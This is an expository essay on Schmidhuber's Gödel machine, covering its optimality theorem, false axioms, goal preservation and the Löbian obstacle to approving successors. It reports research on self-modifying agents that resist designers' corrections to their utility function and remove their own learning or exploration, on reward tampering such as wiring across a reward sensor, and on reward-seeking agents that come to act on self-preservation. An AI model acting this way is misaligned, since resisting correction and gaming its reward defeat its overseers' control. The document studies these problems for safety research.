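Finally, the machine can replace its axioms or add to them. The obvious additions are theorems it has already derived. If a useful theorem takes 50,000 steps to prove, making it an axiom lets every later proof obtain it with a single call of get-axiom. In 2009 Schmidhuber added the condition that the change must be provably useful according to the old axioms, but it is doubtful that the old axioms can prove much about whether new ones are reliable.

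## What the global optimality theorem guarantees

A program that accepts the first improvement it finds can get stuck there and never reach a much better one. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem rules this out for the Gödel machine, in a specific sense. The theorem covers any utility function that can be written as a formula, and it assumes that the formal system is consistent. Under these conditions, whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, starting that rewrite is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one later.

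The proof takes one paragraph. A target theorem compares two futures, one in which switchprog takes over at time t₁ and one in which the present software stays in control. The present software includes the searcher, which would keep looking for rewrites and carry out any it could justify. The value of not switching therefore includes the effects of every rewrite the searcher would later find, each from the moment of its discovery. A proof that switching is better takes all of these rewrites into account without needing to mention any of them.

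Suppose the robot has 1,000 hours left and its present route earns a reward of 1 per hour. If nothing changes, the searcher will find route B after 100 hours, and B earns 3 per hour. Waiting is worth 100 × 1 + 900 × 3 = 2,800. The searcher now has a candidate that installs route A, which earns 2 per hour, and deletes the searcher to save memory. This candidate is worth 2,000, so its target theorem is false and the machine should wait. Another candidate installs route A but leaves the searcher running, so the robot still changes to B after 100 hours. It is worth 100 × 2 + 900 × 3 = 2,900, and the machine may accept it.

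"Globally optimal" thus means better than waiting, not better than every possible program. If a route C would earn 5 per hour but the searcher would never find it in the time left, C doesn't affect the comparison.

With the relaxed target theorem, the conclusion is only that switching is at least as good as waiting. Schmidhuber uses this version for his agent with the empty fridge. A machine that uses it may make changes that achieve nothing, but only if the steps they take don't reduce its reward.

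### One level instead of many

Researchers who build learning programs often add a second program that improves how the first one learns. This raises the question of what improves the second program, and what improves that. Schmidhuber argues that the Gödel machine collapses all these levels into one. A rewrite's value covers the rest of the machine's life, so it includes the rewrite's effect on later rewrites, their effect on still later ones, and so on. If the code for a new route saves a little fuel but damages the searcher, the loss of later improvements counts against it.

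This is also his reply to readers who ask what prevents a later rewrite from being destructive. The reply is correct but limited, because the usual utility function measures an average. Suppose a candidate replaces the slow search for proofs with quick tests. The robot then has a 99 percent chance of earning 3,000 and a 1 percent chance that the tests let through a change that ruins it at once. The expected value is 2,970, which is more than the 2,800 for waiting, so the target theorem holds. Only a different utility function, such as one that scores the worst case, would make the machine refuse.

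Programs that choose their rewrites by measured performance have trouble accounting for the effects that the target theorem includes. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, examine coding agents that edit their own code and prefer the versions with the highest benchmark scores. They found that an agent's score does not match its potential for further self-improvement. This mismatch cannot arise in a Gödel machine, because a single number covers both, but a person or program has to prove something about that number.

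### How the first searcher sets the standard

The guarantee is relative to the axioms, the utility function and the searcher that the machine starts with. The worse that searcher is, the less a rewrite has to achieve to be accepted. Suppose a second robot has a much slower searcher, which would first find route B after 900 hours. For this robot, waiting is worth 900 × 1 + 100 × 3 = 1,200. The candidate that installs route A and deletes the searcher is still worth 2,000, so the robot may accept it. By the theorem, this rewrite is globally optimal for the slow robot, although the fast robot had to reject it.

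This partly supports a complaint in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post presenting research by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on agents that build similar successors. An agent with limited resources cannot find the best action, and a rule that accepts anything "good enough" is too weak. The post mentions Schmidhuber's criterion as a third possibility and calls it underspecified. The criterion specifies precisely when to switch, but the machine's performance after switching depends on a searcher about which the theorem assumes nothing.

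### When consistency is enough

Schmidhuber's proof contains the step that if switching were not better than waiting, the searcher could not prove that it was. This is true of a sound system, but Schmidhuber assumes only consistency. For a machine with a finite life in a predictable world, that is nevertheless enough:

1. Suppose that the machine's life ends after T steps, and that true axioms fix what the hardware and the environment do at each step. One could then calculate both values in the target theorem by following each future to its end.
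2. A formal system with ordinary arithmetic can reproduce any finite calculation line by line. It therefore has a proof of the correct result.
3. If the target theorem is false, the system therefore has a proof that it is false.
4. If the system also had a proof of the target theorem, it would contain a contradiction. A consistent system therefore has no such proof.

The proof in step 2 may be far too long for anyone to write out, but its existence is enough to rule out a proof of the opposite.

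The argument fails if the machine's life has no fixed end. Suppose such a machine is offered a choice, open only at t₁, between a reward of 1,000 at once and a million on the day when another computer, searching through all the proofs of Peano arithmetic, finds a contradiction. The present software would take the 1,000, and switchprog would take the million. If the machine reasons in the consistent but unsound system mentioned earlier, Peano arithmetic with the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, it proves that the day will come. It therefore proves the target theorem, switches, and waits forever for the million.

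If the machine's life ended after 3 × 10¹⁸ steps, the same system could simulate the other computer up to that point and prove that it had found nothing. If the system is consistent, it could not then prove that the million will arrive in time. The false axiom can make a consistent system prove false statements that something will happen *eventually*, but not false statements that a finite calculation can settle.

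Uncertainty about the world changes little, as long as the machine could calculate expected values to any desired accuracy. If two such values differ, a long enough calculation shows which is greater. A consistent system can therefore be wrong only by proving that switching is better when both values are exactly equal, and switching then loses no expected value. But if the expected values come from a mixture of all computable environments, as in AIXI, no computer can calculate them to any desired accuracy, and the theorem needs a sound system rather than just a consistent one.

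One possible objection is that every real machine is finite. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard (2014) notes that, according to current physics, the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information. He recommends defining agents and environments without infinite sets, and proposes a logical theory for such agents that is both consistent and complete, so it leaves no statement undecided. This would resolve the problem of the offer with no time limit, but it would not shorten the calculations, and a complete theory can still describe the wrong universe.

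### False axioms about the world

Step 1 assumed that the axioms about hardware and environment were true. If they are false, the machine can prove that it should make a bad choice, even if its axioms are consistent and its life is finite. Suppose one axiom is that the eastern depot holds 100 litres of fuel, but the depot is empty. The machine can then prove that it should take the route through the eastern valley, where it will run out of fuel.

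A worse problem may arise just before that. When the robot reaches the depot, its sensor reports no fuel, and the machine turns the reading into a theorem. If the axioms include the assumption that a working sensor is accurate, this theorem makes a previously consistent system inconsistent, because the system now contains both "the depot is empty" and "the depot is not empty". The machine can then derive, in a few more lines, a target theorem for whatever program happens to be in switchprog.

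Schmidhuber points out that using probabilities prevents some of these accidents. If the axiom gives the depot a 99 percent chance of holding fuel, an empty depot doesn't contradict it. A designer should therefore state few axioms as certain. But the machine may still drive into the valley because of that axiom when the true chance of finding fuel is only 1 percent.

The post on tiling agents points out that if the axioms are true, the risk does not build up from one proved rewrite to the next. A false axiom may therefore spoil all the rewrites in the same way.

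### Whether the first rewrite ever comes

The theorem covers only rewrites that the machine carries out. A machine that never finds a target theorem also satisfies it, and may do worse than an ordinary program. For example, if the searcher uses half of the steps and reward is proportional to the steps used for driving, the robot gets half the reward it would get by running its problem solver alone. Stopping the search is itself a rewrite, so the machine must first prove that nothing the searcher could still find would add enough reward to make up for the steps it uses.

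Schmidhuber accepts that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine will never prove a target theorem. He also considers an objection from Rice's theorem, a result about which properties of programs are undecidable. He replies that the theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a typical Gödel machine meets a limited number of events. He adds that usually nobody knows beforehand whether a given program can be provably improved, and that the machine can find out by trying, as human researchers do.

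In the discussion of *AI reflection problem*, a 2011 forum post, Slepnev asked whether the search would ever end. Under the optimality theorem, the first rewrite must beat everything the machine could do later, so he expected it to look like an immediate jump to the best strategy. The machine can make that jump if a lever gives the highest possible reward. But sometimes the best strategy is not computable, or cannot be proved best from the axioms. A starting program could then have plenty of room for improvement, and Slepnev saw no reason why the search should stop at any particular improvement. He found no convincing answer in Schmidhuber's writings. He thought Löb's theorem was only one of many possible obstacles, and he left the question open as a hard mathematical problem.

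The example with the two routes shows that the first rewrite does not have to jump to the best strategy. Installing route A and keeping the searcher is a small step, and it beats waiting because it does not delay the search. The difficulty is proving this. On route A the robot sees different things and its memory contains different code, so proof techniques that read the memory may behave differently than they would if the robot had waited. The proof has to rule out that this makes the searcher find B later or not at all. Such a proof may be feasible for a change that speeds up one subroutine and leaves every result the same, but it looks much harder for a change of route.

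A finite life does not settle Slepnev's question either. In a predictable world with a fixed last step, every true target theorem can be proved by following both futures to the end. But writing down what happens at each of T steps takes more than T steps, so the machine's life would end before it finished the proof. Only a proof that avoids the step-by-step calculation can lead to a rewrite, and whether such a proof exists depends on how much regularity can be derived from the axioms.

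Another participant in the discussion thought the demand for certainty would severely limit the machine. It could not even tentatively adopt RSA, a widely used encryption method, without a proof that it is unbreakable. A later comment explains that probabilities do not remove this limit, because the machine averages over possible states of the environment but not over possible answers to a mathematical question. A person might consider an unproved mathematical statement 99 percent likely and act accordingly, but the target theorem cannot include such a probability.

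The same participant noticed that the target theorem avoids some of the trouble with Löb's theorem, because it compares the new design directly with the old one. He did not consider this a solution, since the machine might be willing to rewrite itself as a certain agent but unwilling to let that agent replace it in any other way, for instance by building it as a second robot and then shutting down. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, prefer a framework without this asymmetry. Their agent treats its future versions as part of the environment, so it can judge a radical change to its design the same way it judges an action that leaves its code alone.

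### A searcher that never changes

Much of the difficulty comes from letting the machine rewrite its own searcher. Schmidhuber considers this essential because a fixed search routine can never remove its own enormous constant slowdown. He also writes that the optimality theorem requires all software to be modifiable. The theorem's short proof does not seem to need this. If switchprog could change only the part of the program that acts, the argument would still hold, but "every later rewrite" would cover fewer rewrites.

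Slepnev proposed a simpler design in the 2011 discussion. It consists of an acting program O, which at first does nothing, and a fixed searcher, which is given the utility function and a prior distribution over possible worlds. The searcher goes through all proofs in some formal system. When it finds a proof that another program has a higher expected utility than O, it replaces O with that program and continues. It stops when it finds a proof that the current O is optimal.

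This searcher can't modify itself, but Slepnev argued that the loss is small. A fully self-modifying machine might need a century to find its first self-improvement. The fixed searcher could spend the same century finding a self-modifying program to install as O, which could then improve its own methods, including any searcher it contains. If the fixed searcher keeps half of the computing time, the permanent slowdown is a factor of two, and if it keeps 1 percent, the slowdown is about 1 percent. Schmidhuber's enormous constants would affect only what the fixed searcher still has to find by itself. They would also affect the Gödel machine's first discovery, since it starts with a searcher of the same kind.

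The fixed design also makes many proofs easier. To install route A, its searcher only has to prove that A is better than the present route (2,000 against 1,000 in the example). It doesn't have to predict what it will discover later. It installs A, keeps searching, finds B after 100 hours and ends with 2,900, the same total as the Gödel machine.

But Slepnev's design has no global optimality theorem. Suppose that route A empties a depot on which route B depends. The searcher still installs A, because A is better than the present route, and the robot earns 2,000. A Gödel machine that could prove enough about its own searcher could also prove that waiting was worth 2,800. Slepnev's design is greedy in just the way Schmidhuber wanted to avoid. How much this matters depends on how often an early improvement spoils a later one, which could be quite often in a world with cliffs and limited fuel.

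Slepnev himself noted that his design also shares a weakness with AIXI. It assumes that programs exist outside the world they act on, so O might accidentally destroy its own hardware or the searcher's. One participant in the discussion replied that any fix would force the searcher to reason about itself after all, since it would have to consider what O might do to it. Participants counted this among the most important questions they could not answer. Slepnev also passes quickly over another difficulty. If the new O is to act on proofs of its own, the fixed searcher must first show that acting on them is beneficial. The fixed design makes it easy to speed up ordinary programs, but it does not by itself make it easier to approve a program that will go on to rewrite itself.

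Researchers who replace proofs with tests face a similar choice. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) reports that a fixed test "becomes a ceiling" for a self-improving agent. The researchers let the test get harder as the agent improves. A fixed proof searcher also has a ceiling, because it will never install a program whose advantage its formal system cannot prove. But a changing evaluator needs a standard to guide its changes. In a Gödel machine, that standard is the current utility function, which also governs changes to itself.

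### Which agents keep their goals

A new utility function must be provably better as judged by the old one, but this rule still allows a few changes. A formula that leads to the same choices but takes half as long to evaluate could well pass, because it leaves more steps for earning reward.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined when an agent will keep its goal. At every step in their model, the agent chooses an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. It can make any modification. Utility lies between 0 and 1 per step, and the agent discounts the future by a factor γ, so utility n steps ahead counts γⁿ times as much as utility now. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted utility cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

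Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets its reward for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. Suppose that it expects a total of 6 from playing well. What it does about the bug depends on how it calculates the value of its future:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. After the command, every step scores 1 and the total is 10, so it enters the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is always an optimal policy for such an agent.
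- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing the moves, whatever it does to itself. It expects 6 in either case. It is indifferent to the command and may enter it by accident.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and takes into account that the modified agent will choose the moves. That agent would have no reason to play well and might earn 1 by the original standard. The realistic agent therefore leaves its utility function alone.

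For realistic agents, Everitt and colleagues prove that if the first policy is optimal, every later policy chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function. This holds even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily, whereas earlier work had shown only that some optimal policy would leave itself unchanged. The guarantee covers only the situations the agent actually encounters, so a later policy may choose terrible actions in situations that never arise.

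A Gödel machine evaluates rewrites as a realistic agent does. Its target theorem uses the present utility function to compare the futures with and without the rewrite, and the hardware axioms describe what the rewritten software would do. But the result about realistic agents assumes an optimal initial policy, and a Gödel machine may start with a very poor one.

Even a slight departure from optimality can matter. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered agents whose choices can fall short of the best achievable value by up to ε. With discount factor γ, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) · δ at the first step. An agent that tolerates a loss of ε now will therefore tolerate a loss of ε/γ^(t−1) at step t, which grows exponentially with t. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the tolerated loss reaches the maximum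 possible loss of 10 at step 67. In the worst case, the agent modifies itself into one that achieves nothing from then on.

Tětek and colleagues found no such decline in perfect optimisers with slightly wrong knowledge. If an agent's utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and this limit does not grow with time. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate. Schmidhuber's usual utility function is also less exposed because it adds up rewards without discounting, so a loss in fifty years counts as much as a loss today. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have since sketched other conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time.

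Keeping a goal is desirable only if the goal is right. Everitt and colleagues list several ways a realistic agent can cause trouble. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function and want to correct it, the agent will resist. If they intended the function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning. If the designers made it explore even when this lowers its expected utility, it may remove the exploration. A Gödel machine that can prove the relevant target theorems has the same incentives.

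### Reward as an input signal

The proof that realistic agents keep their utility function does not cover tampering with what the function measures. The chess agent has no reason to change its goal of receiving reward, but it may have a good reason to alter the chess program so that it gives reward after every move. Everitt and colleagues say that their result does not exclude this.

A Gödel machine's software cannot overwrite the input that carries its reward, but the machine can still manipulate that reward by acting on the outside world. If a sensor on the robot sends the reward, and the axioms imply that a wire across the sensor's contacts would produce the highest signal at every step, then a program that attaches the wire may be provably better than waiting. The machine would keep its utility function, and the optimality theorem would apply in full. Schmidhuber calls an environment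 uninteresting if the machine does best there by endlessly stimulating its pleasure centre, but a clever enough machine might turn an interesting environment into an uninteresting one.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied this possibility with a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its own inputs. They considered four types of agent, which seek reward, a particular goal, correct predictions or knowledge. The box undermined the utility function of every type except the knowledge-seeking agent. When the environment could also modify the agent's code, and so in effect kill it, the reward-seeking agent came to resemble one that seeks only to survive. Ring and Orseau argue for these conclusions informally and do not prove them rigorously.

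Schmidhuber's formalism does not require reward inputs. The utility function u(s, Env) may refer to the state of the environment, so it could count the hours the robot's motor actually runs. Putting a wire across the sensor would then add no utility. But the designer would have to write a formula that defines a running motor, and axioms that connect that formula to the sensor readings. The machine would search for the best rewrite according to the formula, including any mistake in it.

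## Why replacing one's own logic is hard to prove safe

A Gödel machine can rewrite its proof searcher and the logic that the searcher uses. After such a rewrite, the machine acts on proofs that the old version never checked. The new searcher will accept only rewrites it has proved useful, but that is a good reason to approve it only if its theorems are true. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent formal system from proving that all its own theorems are true, so an agent cannot prove, in its own formal system, that whatever a successor proves in that system is true. Researchers call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

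### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, and let □P stand for "T has a proof of P". □P is a statement in the language of T, because proofs are strings and checking them is a calculation. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* constructs □P by giving every sentence a code number and writing a formula for "the sentence with this number is provable".

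Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

Suppose P is "the tank is full". Anyone who relies on T would agree that if T proves P, the tank is full. But T can prove that if-then statement only if it can also prove that the tank is full.

Löb's proof resembles an old paradox. Consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, the tank is full." Suppose that it is true. Then the tank is full if the sentence is true, and we are supposing that it is, so the tank is full. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, the tank is full. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and the tank is full whatever the fuel gauge reads. A consistent formal system avoids this paradox because it cannot define truth for its own statements. It can define provability, however, and Löb's proof uses "provable" in place of "true". Let L be a statement for which T proves

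L ↔ (□L → P)

where ↔ means that each side implies the other. In words, L is "If this statement has a proof, then P." T can express L by the same method that lets a program contain its own description.

The proof also needs three facts about □, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A, because it can check the proof.
- T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B. One can put the two proofs together and add a line by modus ponens.
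- T proves □A → □□A, because it can describe the checking of any proof.

Now assume that T proves □P → P. T can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose □L. Since L implies □L → P, the first two conditions give □(□L → P).
2. The third condition gives □□L.
3. From these two results, the second condition gives □P. So □L → □P.
4. By assumption, □P → P. Therefore □L → P.
5. This is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
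6. By the first condition, T also proves □L.
7. P follows from steps 4 and 6.

The assumption comes in only at step 4. Without it, the argument ends with □L → □P, which does no harm.

If T proved □P → P for every statement P, it would therefore prove every statement, including contradictions. So no consistent system can prove that everything it proves is true. Adding this as an axiom does not help, because Löb's theorem also applies to the enlarged system. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P is equivalent to "T is consistent", and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second theorem. But Löb's theorem covers every other statement too. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved at the time. A system that could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true" would also prove the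 hypothesis, even if it were false.

A real searcher examines only proofs up to a certain length, but this limit does not remove the problem. For any single limit, T can prove that P is true if it has a proof within that limit. It does so by checking every string up to the limit until it either finds a proof of P or confirms that there is none. But this takes far too long even for short proofs. Critch showed that a general argument runs into a version of Löb's theorem. Let P(k) be a statement about the number k. If T proves, for all large k at once, that P(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most k symbols, then T proves P(k) for all large enough k.

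The bounded theorem can also be useful. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to a program that cooperates in a game only if it finds a proof, within a length limit k, that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies meet, each one's cooperation depends on the other's, but the theorem shows that both proof searches succeed if k is large enough. The paper also replaces one of Critch's assumptions about how long it takes to check a proof inside the system with a weaker bound that it proves.

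### The question on the SL4 list

In October 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, asked on the advanced-technology mailing list SL4 how the Gödel machine could deal with Löb's theorem. He argued that to adopt a new proof checker, the machine would apparently have to prove that if the checker accepts a statement P, then P is true.

Ames (2004), in *Re: A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, replied that people avoid such trouble by accepting a reasonable level of doubt, and that a designer could make that level arbitrarily small. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with later observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, although he did not show that such agents would approve their successors. A Gödel machine may reason about probabilities, but it still needs a complete proof of its target theorem.

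Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, suggested the weaker condition that whenever the new checker accepts P, either P is true or the old checker would have accepted it too. Wei Dai, another participant, went further and left truth out of the condition. Since a new prover is meant to find the same theorems faster, Dai argued, it is enough to show that the old and new provers have exactly the same theorems.

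A proof that a new proof checker accepts the same proofs as the old one can be quite ordinary. Suppose the old checker compares each line of a proof with all earlier lines, while the new one looks up earlier lines in an index. For a proof of 100,000 lines, the old checker may need about 5 billion comparisons and the new one a few hundred thousand lookups. One only has to show that the index finds every line the old checker would have found, not that the axioms are true.

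Yudkowsky (2004), in the same thread, objected that this does not show the new machine to be an *improvement*. If a machine's problem solver keeps pressing a button that delivers something like a painful electric shock, doubling its speed only doubles the number of shocks. The objection also applies to a faster proof searcher. Suppose the robot has 1,000 hours left and earns 1 per hour. After S hours it will find its next rewrite, and from then on it will earn v per hour. A searcher that is twice as fast finds the same rewrite after S/2 hours. The gain is

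(S/2) · (v − 1)

With S = 100 and v = 3, the faster searcher is worth an extra 100. But if the next rewrite ruins the robot, v is 0 and the faster searcher leaves it 50 worse off. Wei Dai's proof of equivalence shows that the same rewrite will come sooner, but not that v is greater than 1. If the machine can prove only that its searcher will have found a proof in favour of the next rewrite, it has to assume that its own proofs are reliable to conclude that v is greater than 1.

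Yudkowsky then sketched a repair that treats the checker separately from the rest of the machine. To replace its checker, the machine would only have to prove that the new one accepts nothing the old one would reject. For all other rewrites, it would try to prove that expected utility increases, assuming that its checker accepts only correct theorems. He was not sure that this assumption was permissible. The machine would also need some parts it could never rewrite, such as the connection between the checker and everything else, which would weaken Schmidhuber's claim that it can modify all its software. The formal system would have to reason about a full copy of itself, including the test for new checkers. Yudkowsky had not found the necessary mathematics anywhere and warned that the idea might contain a catastrophic flaw.

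Wei Dai thought no separate test was necessary, because one could choose the axioms so that the only way to prove a new checker useful would be to prove that it accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, but faster. Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this. He knew of no formal theory of expected utility that covered programs that prove theorems about other programs, and he did not regard such a theory as a small addition.

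He also wanted an AI that could evaluate a different logic, not just a faster version of the same one. He hoped it could weigh classical mathematics against intuitionistic mathematics, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. Under his own test, a machine could switch from classical to intuitionistic arithmetic, because every theorem of intuitionistic arithmetic is also a theorem of classical arithmetic, but it could not switch back.

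In 2011 Yudkowsky spoke about the problem at the Singularity Summit, and the discussion continued on an internet forum. One participant explained why Wei Dai's solution could not simply be combined with an assumption that the machine is consistent. Suppose the machine accepts a rewrite whenever T proves "if T is consistent, this rewrite is good". It then in effect reasons in a stronger system, T plus the axiom that T is consistent. This may be enough to approve a successor that reasons in T alone, at least about questions that a finite calculation can settle. But the machine could not approve a successor with the same acceptance rule, because that successor would act on theorems of the stronger system, which cannot prove itself consistent either.

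### A faster searcher

In December 2011 the computer scientist Paul Christiano used a simplified Gödel machine, A, to set out the problem. A has a fixed amount of time for a task and spends half this time going through pairs (A′, P), where A′ is a program and P is a possible proof. If P proves that A′ does better at the task than A, then A turns itself into A′. If A finds no such pair, it runs its original problem solver.

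Now let A′ be a version of A with a faster proof checker. This looks like an improvement, and many such improvements could build on one another. Suppose A has 1,000 hours and spends the first 250 doubling the speed of its searcher, the next 125 doubling it again, and so on, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Ten doublings take just under 500 hours. The searcher could then do 100,000 hours of the original searcher's work in 98 hours.

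Before A can approve A′, it has to consider the further rewrites A′ might make. Christiano calls a pair (A″, P) safe if P is not a proof that A″ is better than A′, or if A″ really is better. A can always establish that a given pair is safe, either by repeating the steps of P if the proof is valid or by finding the mistake if it isn't. For this reason, one participant in the forum discussion proposed giving the machine a separate axiom for each proof. Such axioms are harmless, but A does not yet have the proofs that A′ will find, and checking all the candidates in advance would take as long as the search A would hand over to A′.

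A therefore needs a general argument, and the natural one is that whenever A′ proves that A″ is better, A″ is better. Christiano argues that the bounded version of Löb's theorem blocks this argument. If A′ can consider a sufficiently rich set of proofs, A can prove that these rewrites are all safe only if it can prove directly that A″ is better than A′. But then A does not need the additional search, because it could commit to becoming A″ once it has exhausted the other possibilities.

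Christiano had originally planned to give a formal version of this argument, but he found it very difficult and unenlightening. The difficulty is that A only has to prove the weaker claim that A′ will not make a destructive rewrite *if it makes no other rewrite first*, and that condition is very hard to handle. He concludes that a Gödel machine may still be able to improve itself, but that any non-trivial improvement needs a different justification from the one that first comes to mind.

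### Storing algorithms with their proven utility

Christiano also considered a design, in the spirit of Hutter's algorithm M, that never has to evaluate changes to itself. For the first half of its time, agent A goes through pairs (B, P) of an algorithm and a possible proof. If P proves that B will achieve a utility of at least U in the remaining half, A stores B with U. At the halfway point, A chooses the stored algorithm with the highest U and runs it until the end.

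This agent does not have to compare an algorithm with its own future behaviour, and it works well for ordinary algorithms. But the best algorithm A could find may be one that improves itself. It may be much easier to reach a powerful program through a series of successors, each able to design the next, than to find it directly.

For example, suppose B₁ drives a fixed route, and A can prove that it earns at least 400. B₂ starts on the same route but switches to another program whenever it proves, with the same axioms as A, that the other program is better. B₂ would actually earn 900, but to store it with even U = 400, A has to prove that B₂'s proofs won't lead it to adopt a harmful program. A cannot do this by arguing that the proofs are reliable, because they are in A's own formal system. If A has no other argument, it may be able to prove only that B₂ earns at least 0. A then runs B₁, and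 the robot earns 500 less than it would have with B₂.

The fixed searcher that Slepnev proposed earlier in 2011 has the same weakness.

### The step that needs soundness

Fallenstein and Soares express the problem in a model that shows exactly which step of the proof fails. Their agent makes a single observation o and then takes a single action a. The expected utility of this action is EU(o, a), a number between 0 and 1. The agent has three parts:

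- The fallback policy specifies a default action for every observation, such as staying at the depot.
- The suggester may propose a different action a, along with a proof in T that EU(o, a) is at least as high as the expected utility of the default action.
- The verifier checks this proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. Otherwise it takes the default action.

The suggester can be a clever program that nobody fully trusts, because its suggestions have no effect without a valid proof. Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can conclude that the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy. Fallenstein and Soares wanted the agent itself to be able to use this argument when building a successor of the same design.

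Suppose that action a is a rewrite. Afterwards, the successor will make an observation o′ and choose an action π′(o′), with its own suggester, verifier and fallback policy, π′_fb. Its proofs are in a formal system T′. Let EU′ be the expected utility at that stage. The agent's suggester can prove that the rewrite is at least as good as the present default action if T proves three statements:

(1) The expected utility of the rewrite is the average of EU′(o′, π′(o′)) over the possible observations, plus a term for the case where the successor stops working as described.

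(2) If the successor always took its default action, this average would be at least as high as the expected utility of the present default action.

(3) For every o′, EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, π′_fb(o′)).

Fallenstein and Soares assume that T can prove (1) and (2), which are mainly about the world. The third statement is about the successor's design. The proof should go like this:

1. From the successor's code, T proves that for every o′, either π′(o′) is the default action or T′ has a proof that π′(o′) is at least as good as the default action.
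2. If π′(o′) is the default action, both sides of (3) are equal.
3. Otherwise, T′ has a proof of (3) for this o′, so (3) is true for this o′.

The first two steps cause no trouble. To take the third step, T must prove that if an inequality of this kind has a proof in T′, then it is true. For any statement φ(n) about a number n, the general form is

for all n: □_T′ φ(n) → φ(n)

Logicians call this a soundness schema because it contains one such statement for every formula φ. Observations and actions can be coded as numbers, so the schema covers the inequality in (3).

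If T and T′ are the same consistent system, T cannot prove the whole schema, and it usually cannot prove even the part that step 3 needs. If it could prove that part, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that the inequality holds for every observation and *every* action. No action would then be worse than the successor's default action, so the fallback policy would be the worst possible policy.

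Suppose that after the rewrite the road will be dry with probability 0.7 and flooded with probability 0.2, and that the successor will break down with probability 0.1, which is worth 0. The successor's default actions are worth 0.7 on the dry road and 0.2 on the flooded one, so always taking them would give 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.53. This is more than the 0.5 for the present default action, so the rewrite should pass. But unless T can prove (3), it cannot rule out that the successor will find a proof of a false inequality and take an action worth 0 on the dry road. Even if the successor then achieved the maximum of 1 on the flooded road, the total would be only 0.2.

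With only two roads, the agent could instead trace the successor's program on each road and prove in T which action it will take. The agent would then need no general statement about the successor's proofs. But it would have to do all the successor's thinking beforehand, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can think faster or better.

Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that agents will not reason about the physical world in pure logic. They defend the model because logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and they expect self-improving systems to use logic whenever they need very high confidence in a property of a future version.

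The obstacle also arises outside systems of arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once their sentences can refer to themselves. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics.

### Rewrites that need no self-trust

An agent can approve many rewrites without assuming that its own proofs are true. The simplest leave every later decision about rewrites as it was. Suppose a rewrite makes the robot's driving program more efficient, so that it earns 1.2 per hour instead of 1, and leaves the searcher alone. After S hours, the searcher will make its next rewrite, and the rest of the robot's life will be worth V. If S and V are the same in both cases, the values are

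with the rewrite: 1.2 · S + V

without it: 1 · S + V

The difference is 0.2 · S whether V is very high or the searcher is about to ruin the robot, because V appears on both sides and cancels. The machine therefore does not have to establish whether its future proofs are reliable. It must still prove that the change in driving will not affect what the searcher does, which may be difficult if proof techniques read inputs that depend on the route.

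A faster searcher can pass in the same way if the machine uses the time saved for something else. One participant asked Christiano about a successor that behaves exactly like A but runs twice as fast. Christiano answered that if A can prove that its problem solver always does better with more time, A can adopt the faster version and commit to spending less time on proof search. The problem returns when the successor uses its extra speed to examine many more proofs. Schmidhuber's example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines may therefore be easy or hard to justify, depending on how the machine uses the saved steps.

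Some changes to the logic itself are similarly safe. If the machine adds a theorem it has already proved to its axioms, the new system has the same theorems as the old one, because any proof that uses the new axiom can include the axiom's original proof instead. The machine can prove this without knowing whether its theorems are true. It cannot use this argument for a new axiom that lets it prove more.

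Equivalence shows that the new logic reaches only conclusions that the old one would eventually have reached. It does not show that reaching them sooner is beneficial, so Yudkowsky's objection remains. The relaxed target theorem, which requires only that a rewrite does no harm, does not remove the objection either, because a harmful rewrite does more damage the earlier it happens. To be certain of a benefit, the machine would have to delay its later rewrites until they would have happened under the old logic, and give the saved steps to its problem solver. The faster logic would then still help, but much less than the machine's designer might have hoped.

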